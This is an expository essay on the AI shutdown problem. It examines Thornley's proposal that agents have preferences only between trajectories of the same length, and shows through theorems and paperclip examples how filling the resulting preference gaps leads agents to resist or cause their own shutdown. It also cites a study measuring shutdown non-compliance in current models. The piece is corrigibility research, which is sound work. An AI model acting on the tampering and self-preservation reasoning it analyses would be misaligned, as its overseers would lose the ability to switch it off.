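# Completing an agent's preference gaps over trajectory length, and whether shutdown resistance returns

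## The shutdown problem, preference gaps and what it means to fill them

The shutdown problem is the problem of building an AI agent that people can turn off and that is still good at its job. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, splits it into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and pursues its goals competently the rest of the time. The button can stand for any command to stop. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, a broader ideal that also requires an agent to repair its own safety measures and not deceive its programmers.

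A game-playing program such as DeepMind's MuZero poses no shutdown problem, because it has no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it. The problem arises with an agent that has this information, can interfere with shutdown and has goals in the wider world, since most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Current models already show some resistance to shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven models on them. The overall rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% depending on the kind of task, and reached 11.7% for one model on one benchmark.

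Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops one of the three requirements, the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down. That is reasonable for the catastrophic cases Thorstad considers, but the ban is worth keeping for everyday work. An agent that prefers being off is not much use, and it could easily get itself switched off by misbehaving on purpose.

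### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

Thornley models an agent's existence in discrete timesteps. At each timestep, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A trajectory is a possible sequence of all the states and actions up to shutdown, and its trajectory-length is the number of timesteps before shutdown.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) considers an agent that cares only about making paperclips, and writes its trajectories as lists of how many it makes at each timestep. In ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩, the agent makes five paperclips, then four, then shuts down, so the trajectory's length is 2. Only the shutdown command ends a trajectory. If a robot walks under a car at timestep 2, its trajectory continues until the command comes, even if the robot can no longer act. A trajectory in which the command never comes also counts as having a distinct length.

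An agent seldom knows which trajectory an action will lead to. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the paperclip agent realises that people want to turn it off. It can allow this, or it can give up one paperclip's worth of effort in order to resist. Thornley gives the two options these numbers:

| Option | Shutdown after one timestep | Shutdown after two timesteps |
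|---|---|---|
| Allow | ⟨1, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 | ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 |
| Resist | ⟨0, shutdown⟩, probability 0.1 | ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, probability 0.9 |

Allow and Resist are same-length lotteries because each gives positive probability to lengths 1 and 2 and to no others, even though Allow probably leads to stopping now and Resist to carrying on. Whatever a competent agent does, it will not be absolutely certain that shutdown will come, or that it won't. Thornley therefore expects every real decision about shutdown to be a choice between same-length lotteries.

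In this literature, "preference" is a technical term for a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose at random, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. The word could also mean feeling happier about X or judging X to be better. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses the behavioural definition because what an agent does about shutdown is what matters, and because it roughly fits how people talk. We would say that someone who picks X 100% of the time prefers it, and that someone who picks X 60% of the time has no preference.

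On this definition, an agent that picks the longer trajectory 99 times in 100 lacks a preference, just as an agent that tosses a fair coin does. So the statement that an agent has "no preference" about when it shuts down is less reassuring than it sounds.

### Two ways to have no preference

Decision theorists distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by sweetening, or slightly improving, one of the two options and checking whether the agent then reliably chooses it.

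An agent is indifferent between two options when it prefers neither, but any improvement ("sweetening") or worsening of either one, however small, would give it a preference. Thornley's forum post *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) gives the example of two identical envelopes, each holding three dollar bills. If a dollar is added to or removed from either envelope, you will take the one with more money every time.

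A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that survives some improvement or worsening of one of them. Thornley's example is ice cream. On Monday the shop has pistachio and mint, and you choose at random. On Tuesday the chocolate chips have arrived, so the choice is pistachio or mint choc chip, and you still choose at random. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and you reliably choose mint choc chip over plain mint. You prefer mint with the chips, but adding them did not make you prefer it to pistachio.

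We can't assign numbers to the flavours so that preferred flavours get higher numbers and flavours get equal numbers when the agent has no preference between them. That would require u(pistachio) = u(mint), u(pistachio) = u(mint choc chip) and u(mint choc chip) > u(mint), which is a contradiction. An agent's preferences are incomplete if they have at least one gap. Otherwise they are complete, and any lack of preference is indifference.

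A gap is easier to prove than indifference, because one sweetening that fails to tip the choice is enough. Proving indifference requires showing that every possible sweetening and souring tips the choice, since a large enough change may well tip it even when there is a gap. For example, you might have a gap between pistachio and mint choc chip, but if you dislike raisins, you would prefer the pistachio once the shop added them to the mint.

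### Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories

Thornley's proposal is to train agents with very large gaps in one particular place. The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, and it has two clauses:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

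A paperclip agent that satisfies POST prefers ⟨1, shutdown⟩ to ⟨0, shutdown⟩, and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, because in each pair it makes one more paperclip in the same span of time. It has no preference between either short trajectory and either long one. These are preference gaps rather than indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and each long trajectory would also have to be indifferent between the two long ones, and this agent prefers one of them. The gaps are much wider than the one at the ice cream shop, since even a million extra paperclips in the long trajectory would not make the agent prefer it to the short one.

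Thornley proposed POST because theorems by Soares and co-authors and by Thornley suggest that an agent with complete preferences will often try to cause or prevent its own shutdown. These theorems don't apply to an agent with preference gaps. The hope is that such an agent will never give anything up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths (a condition called Neutrality), and so will rarely resist shutdown, since resisting nearly always requires giving something up.

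Training uses a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length. Thornley and colleagues used it to train simple agents in small grid-shaped worlds to choose at random between lengths. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to deep reinforcement learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

Thorstad objects that the gaps reduce performance too much. In one of Thorstad's examples, the agent has two timesteps to collect coins, unless it steps on a button that adds three more timesteps. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to press the button and collects both coins on the grid. A POST-trained agent presses it about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra time would bring. Outside the gridworld, agents choose between same-length lotteries, so this kind of random choice is less likely. The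 underlying objection still holds, because an agent that ignores how long it will run gives up whatever it could have gained by running longer. This is one reason to doubt that the gaps will last, since rewarding an agent for total output gives it a reason to fill them with a preference for longer trajectories.

### Completion

A completion is any way of filling an agent's preference gaps that keeps every preference the agent already had. If the agent preferred mint choc chip to mint before, it still does afterwards, but it now also ranks pistachio against both.

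An agent's existing preferences can usually be completed in many ways. Among the four trajectories in the table above, a POST-satisfying paperclip agent has two preferences and four gaps. We can complete these preferences into a single ranking by working from the top down, placing at each rank the best remaining short trajectory, the best remaining long trajectory, or both as a tie. There are thirteen ways to do this, six without ties and seven with at least one.

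One of the thirteen ranks the lives by total paperclips, from most to least: ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ (three), ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ (two), ⟨1, shutdown⟩ (one) and ⟨0, shutdown⟩ (none). An agent that maximizes the expected total will resist shutdown, because Resist yields 1.8 paperclips on average (0.9 × 2) and Allow yields 1.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3).

Another ranking orders lives by how well each went for its length. Then ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ tie for first place, and ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ tie for last. Allow is now certain to lead to a first-place life and Resist to a last-place one, so the agent allows shutdown. Because the agent is indifferent between tied lives, one more paperclip in either first-place life would break that tie. A third ranking puts both short lives above both long ones, so the agent has a reason to get itself shut down.

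All three agents started with the same preferences, so if we know only that an agent has completed its preferences, we can say almost nothing about whether it will resist shutdown. We need to ask four further questions.

The three rankings just described are of whole trajectories, but a completion can instead rank only lotteries. Thornley argues that a POST-satisfying agent which meets some further conditions will have complete preferences over same-length lotteries, and so over every choice it faces once deployed, while the gaps between shorter and longer trajectories remain. An agent's preferences can therefore be complete in one domain and have gaps in another. A rule may also settle only the decision at hand. For example, someone who takes whichever tub is nearer the till picks a flavour without ranking the flavours.

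An agent may fill a preference gap with a preference, with indifference or with a coin toss, and its choices can help show which. An agent with a preference makes the same choice every time. Indifference and a coin toss look alike until someone improves one of the options. The indifferent agent then settles on the improved option, while the agent that tosses a coin may keep choosing at random. Indifference cannot fill all of a POST-satisfying agent's gaps, because an agent that prefers one long life to another can be indifferent between a short life and at most one of them.

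The coin toss is Thornley's own assumption about how an agent chooses between options when it has a preference gap. Under a condition called Maximality, the agent rules out any option if it prefers another available one, then chooses at random among the rest. Offered all three ice creams, it rules out plain mint and picks at random between the other two. This settles the decision, but the preference gap remains. Choosing at random is the mildest of the three fillings, but it is not a safeguard by itself, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between resisting shutdown and allowing it would resist half the time.

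The way an agent's preference gaps are filled may be one fixed ranking, or it may vary with the situation or with past choices. Some theorists hold that an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo. On that view, the filling depends on what the agent already has. But as Thornley points out, some sets of options have no obvious status quo. Shutdown looks like such a case, because the status quo could be either the agent continuing to run or the operators carrying out their plan to shut it down.

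Past choices can also matter when an agent makes a series of swaps. An agent with the ice cream preferences might swap mint choc chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, which means turning down the second swap because it started with mint choc chip. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let the past govern one's preferences like this. Thornley replies that for engineering purposes it is enough that agents can do it.

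*Will the agent give something up to act on it?* The paperclip agent has to give up a paperclip to resist. It would never do so if the filling applied only when the options were otherwise equal, but it would if it ranked them by total paperclips. The two fillings could look identical in a test where resistance required no sacrifice. This question bears most directly on safety, because operators can usually make resistance require a sacrifice but can seldom inspect an agent's ranking.

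Completions of these kinds could come from tie-breaking, learned tendencies or drift. The simplest is tie-breaking, where a designer adds a rule, or the agent adopts one, for choosing between options that the agent's preferences leave open. Learned tendencies come from training. Ordinary reinforcement learning already encourages them, because when an agent can always tell which state it is in, there is an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. An agent that learns such a policy has complete preferences by the behavioural definition. Through drift, which is slower, an agent may come to act on a ranking that nobody gave it and that it did not have at the start, either over a long run of choices or while planning for one.

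## What the shutdown theorems say about an agent without gaps

A group of theorems about shutdown may apply to an agent that has completed its preferences, by whatever route. The oldest, from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), apply to agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents and make it easier to see which assumption leads to which bad behaviour.

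### Choosing a payoff for shutdown

In Soares and colleagues' three-step model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent scores points by its ordinary goal if the button isn't pressed, and gets a fixed payoff for shutting down if it is. The designers must choose the size of that payoff.

Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10 points, and the agent expects the shutdown button to be pressed with probability 0.5. It can cut that probability to 0.1 by giving up one point of its ordinary score. If shutting down is worth 4 points, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) and interfering is worth 8.5 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4), so the agent interferes. It will do the same whenever shutting down is worth less than 7.75 points. If it can instead give up one point to raise the probability of a press to 0.9, it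 will do so whenever shutting down is worth more than 10.25 points.

With a payoff between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent leaves the button alone. This safe band shrinks as the agent loses fewer points by interfering. If it loses a tenth of a point, the band runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, even when interfering loses the agent points, it will use any given method of making a press less likely if the payoff is low enough, and any given method of making a press more likely if the payoff is high enough.

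A shutdown payoff of exactly 10 would work however easy it is to cause or prevent the button press, but only while the ordinary goal is also worth exactly 10. If the agent wins the lottery, carrying on becomes worth more than shutdown, so the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If its plans go badly, carrying on becomes worth less, so it has a reason to cause the press.

Anyone who maximizes an average will give up some value to make the better outcome more likely, whether or not shutdown is involved. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares the agent to a gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10. The gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to three quarters, because the average winnings go up from $55 to $70.

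### The First Theorem: from preferences to tampering

Thornley's First Theorem doesn't use the points. In the situation it concerns, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These options affect only the probability of a press. For example, the agent might expect a press with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise it keeps running.

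In Thornley's statement, the theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. (To weakly prefer X to Y is to prefer it or be indifferent.)
- Backward Induction: the agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would do after each action and judges the action accordingly.
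- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care about tampering as such. If two trajectories differ only in whether it tried to tamper, it is indifferent between them.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X rather than Y.

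Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause the button to be pressed.

The proof, in outline, starts with an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down. What follows a press is the same whichever action the agent took, apart from the action itself, and so is what follows no press. The two indifference conditions therefore let us treat shutting down and carrying on as two prizes, and Transitivity ensures that the agent's preference between them is the same for all three actions. By Backward Induction, the agent sees leaving the button alone as a 50% chance of carrying on, preventing the press as a 90% chance and causing it as a 10% chance. By Better Chances, it prefers the 90% chance to the other two, so it always tries to prevent the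 press. If the agent instead prefers shutting down, the same steps show that it prefers the 10% chance, so it always tries to cause the press.

The Better Chances condition turns a preference between outcomes into a preference about their odds. Without it, an agent could prefer carrying on but not care whether its chance of doing so was 50% or 90%. The condition applies however weak the preference is and however small the change in odds. An agent that expects one extra paperclip from carrying on will tamper to lower the probability of a button press from 0.5 to 0.499, since tampering has no downside in this setting.

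Completeness is not among the six conditions, so an agent with gaps can satisfy them all. But the theorem predicts tampering only from an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down or the reverse, and an agent that has preferences only between lotteries of the same length has neither preference. Because Better Chances contains an "if and only if", this agent also has no preference among the three actions and would choose among them at random. The case for POST therefore depends on tampering having some downside for the agent.

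Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it tells us much about real shutdowns, because in Thornley's setting nobody has asked the agent to shut down. An agent that receives a request learns that people are alarmed enough to want it off. It should then think a catastrophe more likely if it carries on, and many agents would prefer to shut down as a result. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also distinguish between obeying a request and defying it, which breaks the condition of indifference to tampering. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

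The argument about evidence changes what the agent prefers but doesn't refute the theorem. Under the same six conditions, an agent that comes to think continuing is worse than shutting down will try to get the shutdown button pressed. The argument also works better for some goals than for others. An agent that cares only about paperclips might learn from people's alarm that it is about to do something terrible to them, but get no reason to expect fewer paperclips.

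The argument about obedience requires an agent that cares enough about people's wishes. Thornley doubts that training could assure us of this. An agent that loses reward for each known way of blocking the button may learn to avoid only those ways, and an aversion that lasts through training may fail when the agent sees a chance to achieve far more than it could before. Thorstad replies that there is a big difference between an agent that doesn't always do what people want and one that causes an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. I think that is a fair reply to anyone who treats the theorem as proof that catastrophe is likely, but it doesn't help much with making sure that a particular agent can be turned off.

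Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose making obedience absolute. They first re-prove Thornley's results assuming that preferences about the shutdown instruction are independent of preferences about the task, then drop that assumption. In their design, whether shutting down is better depends on what the human has just said, and following the instruction takes priority over any amount of success at the task. This addresses the worry that a big enough prize could outweigh the aversion, but the agent might still block the button in unforeseen ways, because it has to learn what counts as evading an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues note that such context-dependent preferences are hard to learn from preference data.

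### The Second Theorem: why such preferences are common

The First Theorem would rarely apply to an agent that hardly ever had a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent without gaps will often have such preferences. If an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and lacks a preference between X and Y, then it prefers any improved version of X to Y, and prefers Y to any worsened version of X. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

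Completeness implies that if the agent has no preference between X and Y, it is indifferent between them. If it also prefers X+ to X, then Transitivity implies that it prefers X+ to Y. The other three cases of the proof work the same way.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent trained to discover facts. It might have a short life or a long one, and discover from zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it must mostly prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose it always does. There are six short trajectories and six long ones, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long.

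Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory. For example, if the short trajectory with three facts ties with the long one with three facts, the agent must rank that short trajectory above the long one with two facts and below the long one with four. So at most six of the 36 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

If there are exactly six ties, they have to match zero facts with zero, one with one and so on, because any other matching would contradict the agent's preference for more facts. The agent then prefers the long life in 15 of the remaining 30 pairs and the short life in the other 15. This is as close to neutral as a complete and transitive agent can get in the example, and it still has plenty of reasons to interfere, both to get a longer life and to get a shorter one.

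The problem gets worse as the agent makes finer distinctions within each length. If each length has 100 possible numbers of facts, there are 10,000 pairs between lengths and at most 100 ties, so the agent can lack a preference in no more than 1% of the pairs. A real agent's preferences may be less regular, but the more differences it notices within each length, the smaller the share of pairs between lengths that can be ties.

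### Why the gaps can't all be ties

Transitivity rules out completing the agent's preferences by turning every gap into indifference, which would have left it not caring when it shuts down. Suppose the fact-finding agent is indifferent between the long life with three facts and each of two equally short lives, one with four facts and one with five. Then it weakly prefers the short life with four facts to the long life, and the long life to the short life with five. By Transitivity, it weakly prefers the short life with four facts to the one with five, which contradicts its preference for more facts in the same span of time.

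The same argument applies to every pair of trajectories of the same length. A transitive agent with all these ties would therefore be indifferent to how many facts it finds, which would make it useless.

An intransitive agent could formally have all these ties. *The shutdown problem* defines indifference between two options as weakly preferring each to the other, and an agent could meet that definition across every gap while preferring more facts within each length. But such an agent chooses exactly as an agent with gaps does, reliably within a length and at random between lengths. Improving a short life doesn't lead it to choose that life over the long one, so by the sweetening test it has gaps, even though the definition counts them as indifference.

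### The Third Theorem: what a patient agent will give up

Tampering uses no resources in the First Theorem, but in practice it takes time, energy and computing power. The Third Theorem suggests that needing these resources often won't deter a patient agent from tampering.

The theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also assumes that a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. Another assumption, which Thornley calls Pareto Indifference, is that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown. The last condition is patience, which means being willing to accept less at an earlier timestep for the sake of enough at a later one, and unwilling to make the opposite trade when the later loss is too large. An agent with no patience would consider only the next timestep, and Thornley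 expects that it would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

Thornley works through a case with the fact-finding agent. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts at timestep 2 than 50 facts at timestep 1, all else equal. This takes only modest patience: an agent that valued a fact at the next timestep at half a fact now would make that choice, since half of 101 is 50.5. Suppose too that the agent sees no value in an extra timestep in which it finds nothing. The argument then goes as follows:

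1. The agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because it is patient.
2. It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because the extra timestep adds nothing.
3. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

So the agent would give up 50 facts at timestep 1 to avoid shutdown at timestep 2. It is willing to use the resources that would have gone to finding those facts to stay on instead. A perfectly patient agent, which values facts equally whenever they come, would give up 100.

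The second step could fail if the agent dislikes running for longer, but then the agent will give up facts to be shut down sooner. Suppose it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩, and is patient enough to prefer ⟨50, 50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨60, 30, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨50, shutdown⟩ to ⟨60, 30, shutdown⟩, so it would give up ten facts at timestep 1 to be shut down early.

The general proof has the same structure. An agent with complete preferences prefers the longer life, prefers the shorter one, or is indifferent. If it prefers the longer life, it would make some early sacrifice to prevent shutdown. If it prefers the shorter one, it would make some early sacrifice to cause shutdown. If it is indifferent, both are true, because its patience means there is an improved version of the longer life that it prefers to the shorter one and a worsened version that it doesn't.

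POST blocks this argument at the second step. An agent with POST can be as patient as we like, because patience only involves comparing lives of the same length. But the agent has no preference between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, and isn't indifferent between them either, so we can't infer what it would give up to run for longer. A completion adds either a preference or indifference between the two.

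Thornley also considers making agents impatient by giving them less reward for later achievements. An impatient agent will give up less to interfere with the shutdown button, but it will also be worse at any task that requires investment. The approach works only if people can ensure that tampering requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

The Third Theorem compares trajectories that are certain to happen, but real agents choose between lotteries. An agent that would give up 50 facts for a guaranteed extra timestep may not give them up for a 1% better chance of one. How much it will give up for better odds depends on how it ranks lotteries, which the theorem does not determine.

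### What the theorems predict about completions

Suppose an agent satisfies POST, and we fill its preference gaps so that its preferences over trajectories are complete, transitive and independent of the option set. Let A and B be two trajectories of the same length, with A preferred to B, and let C be any trajectory of a different length. The agent must prefer C to B, or A to C, or both. If it doesn't prefer C to B, then by Completeness it weakly prefers B to C. Since it prefers A to B, it then prefers A to C by Transitivity. Every transitive completion therefore creates preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

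These preferences lead to tampering if Better Chances and the other conditions of the First Theorem hold, and if the shutdown button determines which of the trajectories the agent gets. Suppose A and B are short and C is long. If the agent prefers C to B, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed when pressing it would lead to B and not pressing it would lead to C. If the agent prefers A to C, it will try to cause the button to be pressed when pressing it would lead to A and not pressing it would lead to C.

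The prediction leaves open which way the agent will interfere and how often. Both depend on how the agent's preferences are completed and which choices it faces. An agent whose work goes better with more time will mostly face choices that favour staying on. Thornley describes the safe case as a "knife edge", where the agent is exactly indifferent between the short and long trajectories.

The argument about A, B and C also requires a completion over trajectories, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has complete preferences only over same-length lotteries.

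### Conditions that a safe completion could break

If a completed agent is to leave the button alone wherever it is placed, it has to break at least one of the conditions. The three theorems rely on them as follows:

| Condition | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better Chances | Yes | No | No |
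| Backward Induction | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Yes | No | No |
| Pareto Indifference | No | No | Yes |
| Patience | No | No | Yes |

The point of POST was to break Completeness, and an agent whose preferences over trajectories have been completed no longer does so. An agent without Backward Induction or patience would be hard to use, and an aversion to tampering is a separate safeguard that an agent could have with or without preference gaps. The remaining conditions worth examining are Transitivity, Option Set Independence and Better Chances.

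Violating Transitivity looks unpromising. Thornley finds it hard to see how that would keep an agent from tampering, given Transitivity's role in the proof of the First Theorem. The all-ties agent is a partial exception, but only because it behaves as if it still had preference gaps.

Option Set Independence is a more serious candidate. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function. If somebody presses the button, this term adds enough utility to make the press worth exactly what the agent would have expected without one. The term changes with the agent's situation, so the agent stays indifferent to a press even if it wins the lottery. *Corrigibility* proves that such an agent won't sacrifice any of its ordinary utility merely to change the probability of a press.

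They also show two ways it goes wrong. The agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't accept any inconvenience to ensure that the machines it builds obey a shutdown command. It also has an incentive to get the button pressed whenever it receives bad news. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. The top-up raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the top-up might fix this problem, but they find the agent's neglect of shutdown commands in the machines it builds harder to fix, because the top-up itself causes it.

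Thornley calls Better Chances a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. A fact-finding agent would be useless if it didn't care whether it had a 10% or a 90% chance of finding five facts rather than none. That example compares outcomes of the same length, whereas tampering with the button shifts probability between different lengths. An agent could in principle respect Better Chances within a length and ignore it across lengths, as it would if it ranked lotteries without regard to how likely each length was. Such an agent might prefer a long trajectory to a short one and still do nothing to make the long one more likely. By contrast, a completion that puts every trajectory on one fixed utility scale and maximizes expected value satisfies Transitivity, Option Set Independence and Better Chances.

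## Filling the gaps with one utility scale

The most direct way to complete an agent's preferences is to put all its trajectories on one utility scale and have it maximize expected utility. Every lottery then has an expected utility, so the agent can compare any two. This doesn't determine how the utilities of short trajectories compare with those of long ones, and whether the agent resists shutdown depends on that comparison.

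### A scale and an offset for each length

Suppose the paperclip agent maximizes expected paperclips when it compares lotteries over lives of the same length. If we doubled all its utilities for that length, or added five to each, it would still rank those lotteries the same way. Its preferences among long lives therefore don't determine how much a long life is worth compared with a short one.

This leaves two numbers free for each length. If a completion maximizes expected utility and keeps the preferences the agent already had within each length, then every trajectory of a given length must be worth

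a × (its utility within that length) + b

where a is positive. The scale, a, is how much a paperclip counts in a life of that length. The offset, b, is what the agent gains or loses just by having a life of that length. A negative offset on long lives works like a toll for running longer, and a positive offset works like a bonus.

Only the comparison between lengths matters, so we can set a = 1 and b = 0 for lives of length 1 and vary a and b for length 2. Some choice of a and b produces each of the thirteen rankings of the four paperclip trajectories. If a = 1 for length 2, then b = 0 ranks lives by total paperclips, b = −2 ranks them by how well they went for their length, and any b below −3 puts both short lives above both long ones.

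The shutdown payoff in *Corrigibility* is an offset of this kind, added to the branch where the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues point out that its size matters only before someone presses the button, because after that the agent shuts down as long as doing so gives it more utility than continuing.

### Which offsets are safe

We can work out the safe offsets for the choice between Allow and Resist. To test for both kinds of interference, we need a third option, Cause, in which the agent gives up the same paperclip to make early shutdown almost certain. Cause leads to ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.99 and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.01. With a = 1 and an offset of b on the long lives, the three options are worth:

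- Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (3 + b) = 1.2 + 0.1b
- Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (2 + b) = 1.8 + 0.9b
- Cause: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (2 + b) = 0.02 + 0.01b

The agent prefers Allow to Resist if b is below −0.75, and to Cause if b is above about −13.1, so it lets people shut it down when b is between those two values.

| Offset on long lives | Allow | Resist | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
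| 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.02 | Resist |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| −4 | 0.8 | −1.8 | −0.02 | Allow |
| −14 | −0.2 | −10.8 | −0.12 | Cause |

With an offset of −4, the agent prefers every short trajectory to every long one but still leaves the button alone. Early shutdown is already 90% likely, and making it nine percentage points more likely would mean giving up a whole paperclip, when the agent would give up at most 0.18 of one.

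This good behaviour depends on people being about to shut the agent down anyway. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of early shutdown is only 0.1 if the agent does nothing. With the same offset of −4, doing nothing is worth −0.8 and Cause is still worth −0.02, so the agent gives up the paperclip to get itself shut down. For the agent to be safe on both days, the offset has to lie between about −3.1 and −0.75.

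### The safe range moves with the stakes

Now suppose the agent can make 20 paperclips in the second timestep instead of 2, with the original choice otherwise unchanged. Allow is worth 3 + 0.1b, Resist 18 + 0.9b and Cause 0.2 + 0.01b. The agent allows shutdown only if the offset is between about −31.1 and −18.75. This range doesn't overlap with the earlier one, so no single offset makes the agent allow shutdown in both cases. An agent with an offset of −2, which was neutral before, now values Resist at 16.2 and Allow at 2.8.

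The net value of the second timestep is the number of paperclips the agent would make in it plus the offset. The agent allows shutdown if this value is between about −11.1 and 1.25, whatever the number of paperclips. So if the agent would make 18 more paperclips in that timestep, the offsets at which it allows shutdown all fall by 18.

As with the shutdown payoff, the range shrinks when interfering uses up fewer paperclips. If it used up a tenth of a paperclip, the range in the first case would run only from about −3.1 to −1.9. So the paperclips used up by interfering widen Thornley's knife edge into a range, but a fixed offset can't shift with that range when the agent's prospects change.

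Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a simulated car factory. The agent in charge earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, and it can give up one car in ten to lobby for a later or earlier press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 2 points the agent didn't lobby, because the rewards before and after the press were equal. At 1.5 it lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 to bring it forward.

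Engineers can also change an offset without meaning to. Many reinforcement learning agents add up their rewards over time, so subtracting a constant from every reward penalises each extra timestep. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an idealised agent that knows its environment and treats death as a state with zero reward for ever. They prove that the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks out such an action if the rewards are shifted to run from −1 to 0. The shift doesn't change how the agent ranks equally long lives, so a test that compared only those would not detect it.

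### Shrinking the scale doesn't help

The agent may resist because long trajectories contain too much of what it wants. We could give the paperclips in them very little weight, so that the agent gains almost nothing by staying on. If we set a = 0.01 and b = 0 for length 2, and return to the case where the second timestep yields two paperclips, Allow is worth 0.903 and Resist 0.018, so the agent doesn't resist.

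But ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ is now worth 0.03 and ⟨1, shutdown⟩ is worth 1, so the agent strongly prefers the shorter trajectory. It will give up to 0.088 paperclips at timestep 1 to raise its chance of early shutdown from 0.9 to 0.99. On the ordinary day, when the chance starts at 0.1, it will give up to 0.87 paperclips to raise it to 0.99.

Adding an offset to the shrunken scale can make the agent resist shutdown again. With an offset of 0.97, ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩ is worth exactly 1, the same as ⟨1, shutdown⟩, and the agent allows shutdown. But if the second timestep yields 20 paperclips, Resist is worth 1.053 and Allow 1.018, so the agent resists. The extra paperclips add little value, but the agent also loses little by giving up one paperclip to get them, at least in the long life it is now likely to have. The offset can also give the agent a reason to get itself shut down again. If it could make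 five paperclips in the first timestep, the short life would be worth 5 and the long one about 1.

### Utility indifference: an offset that keeps up

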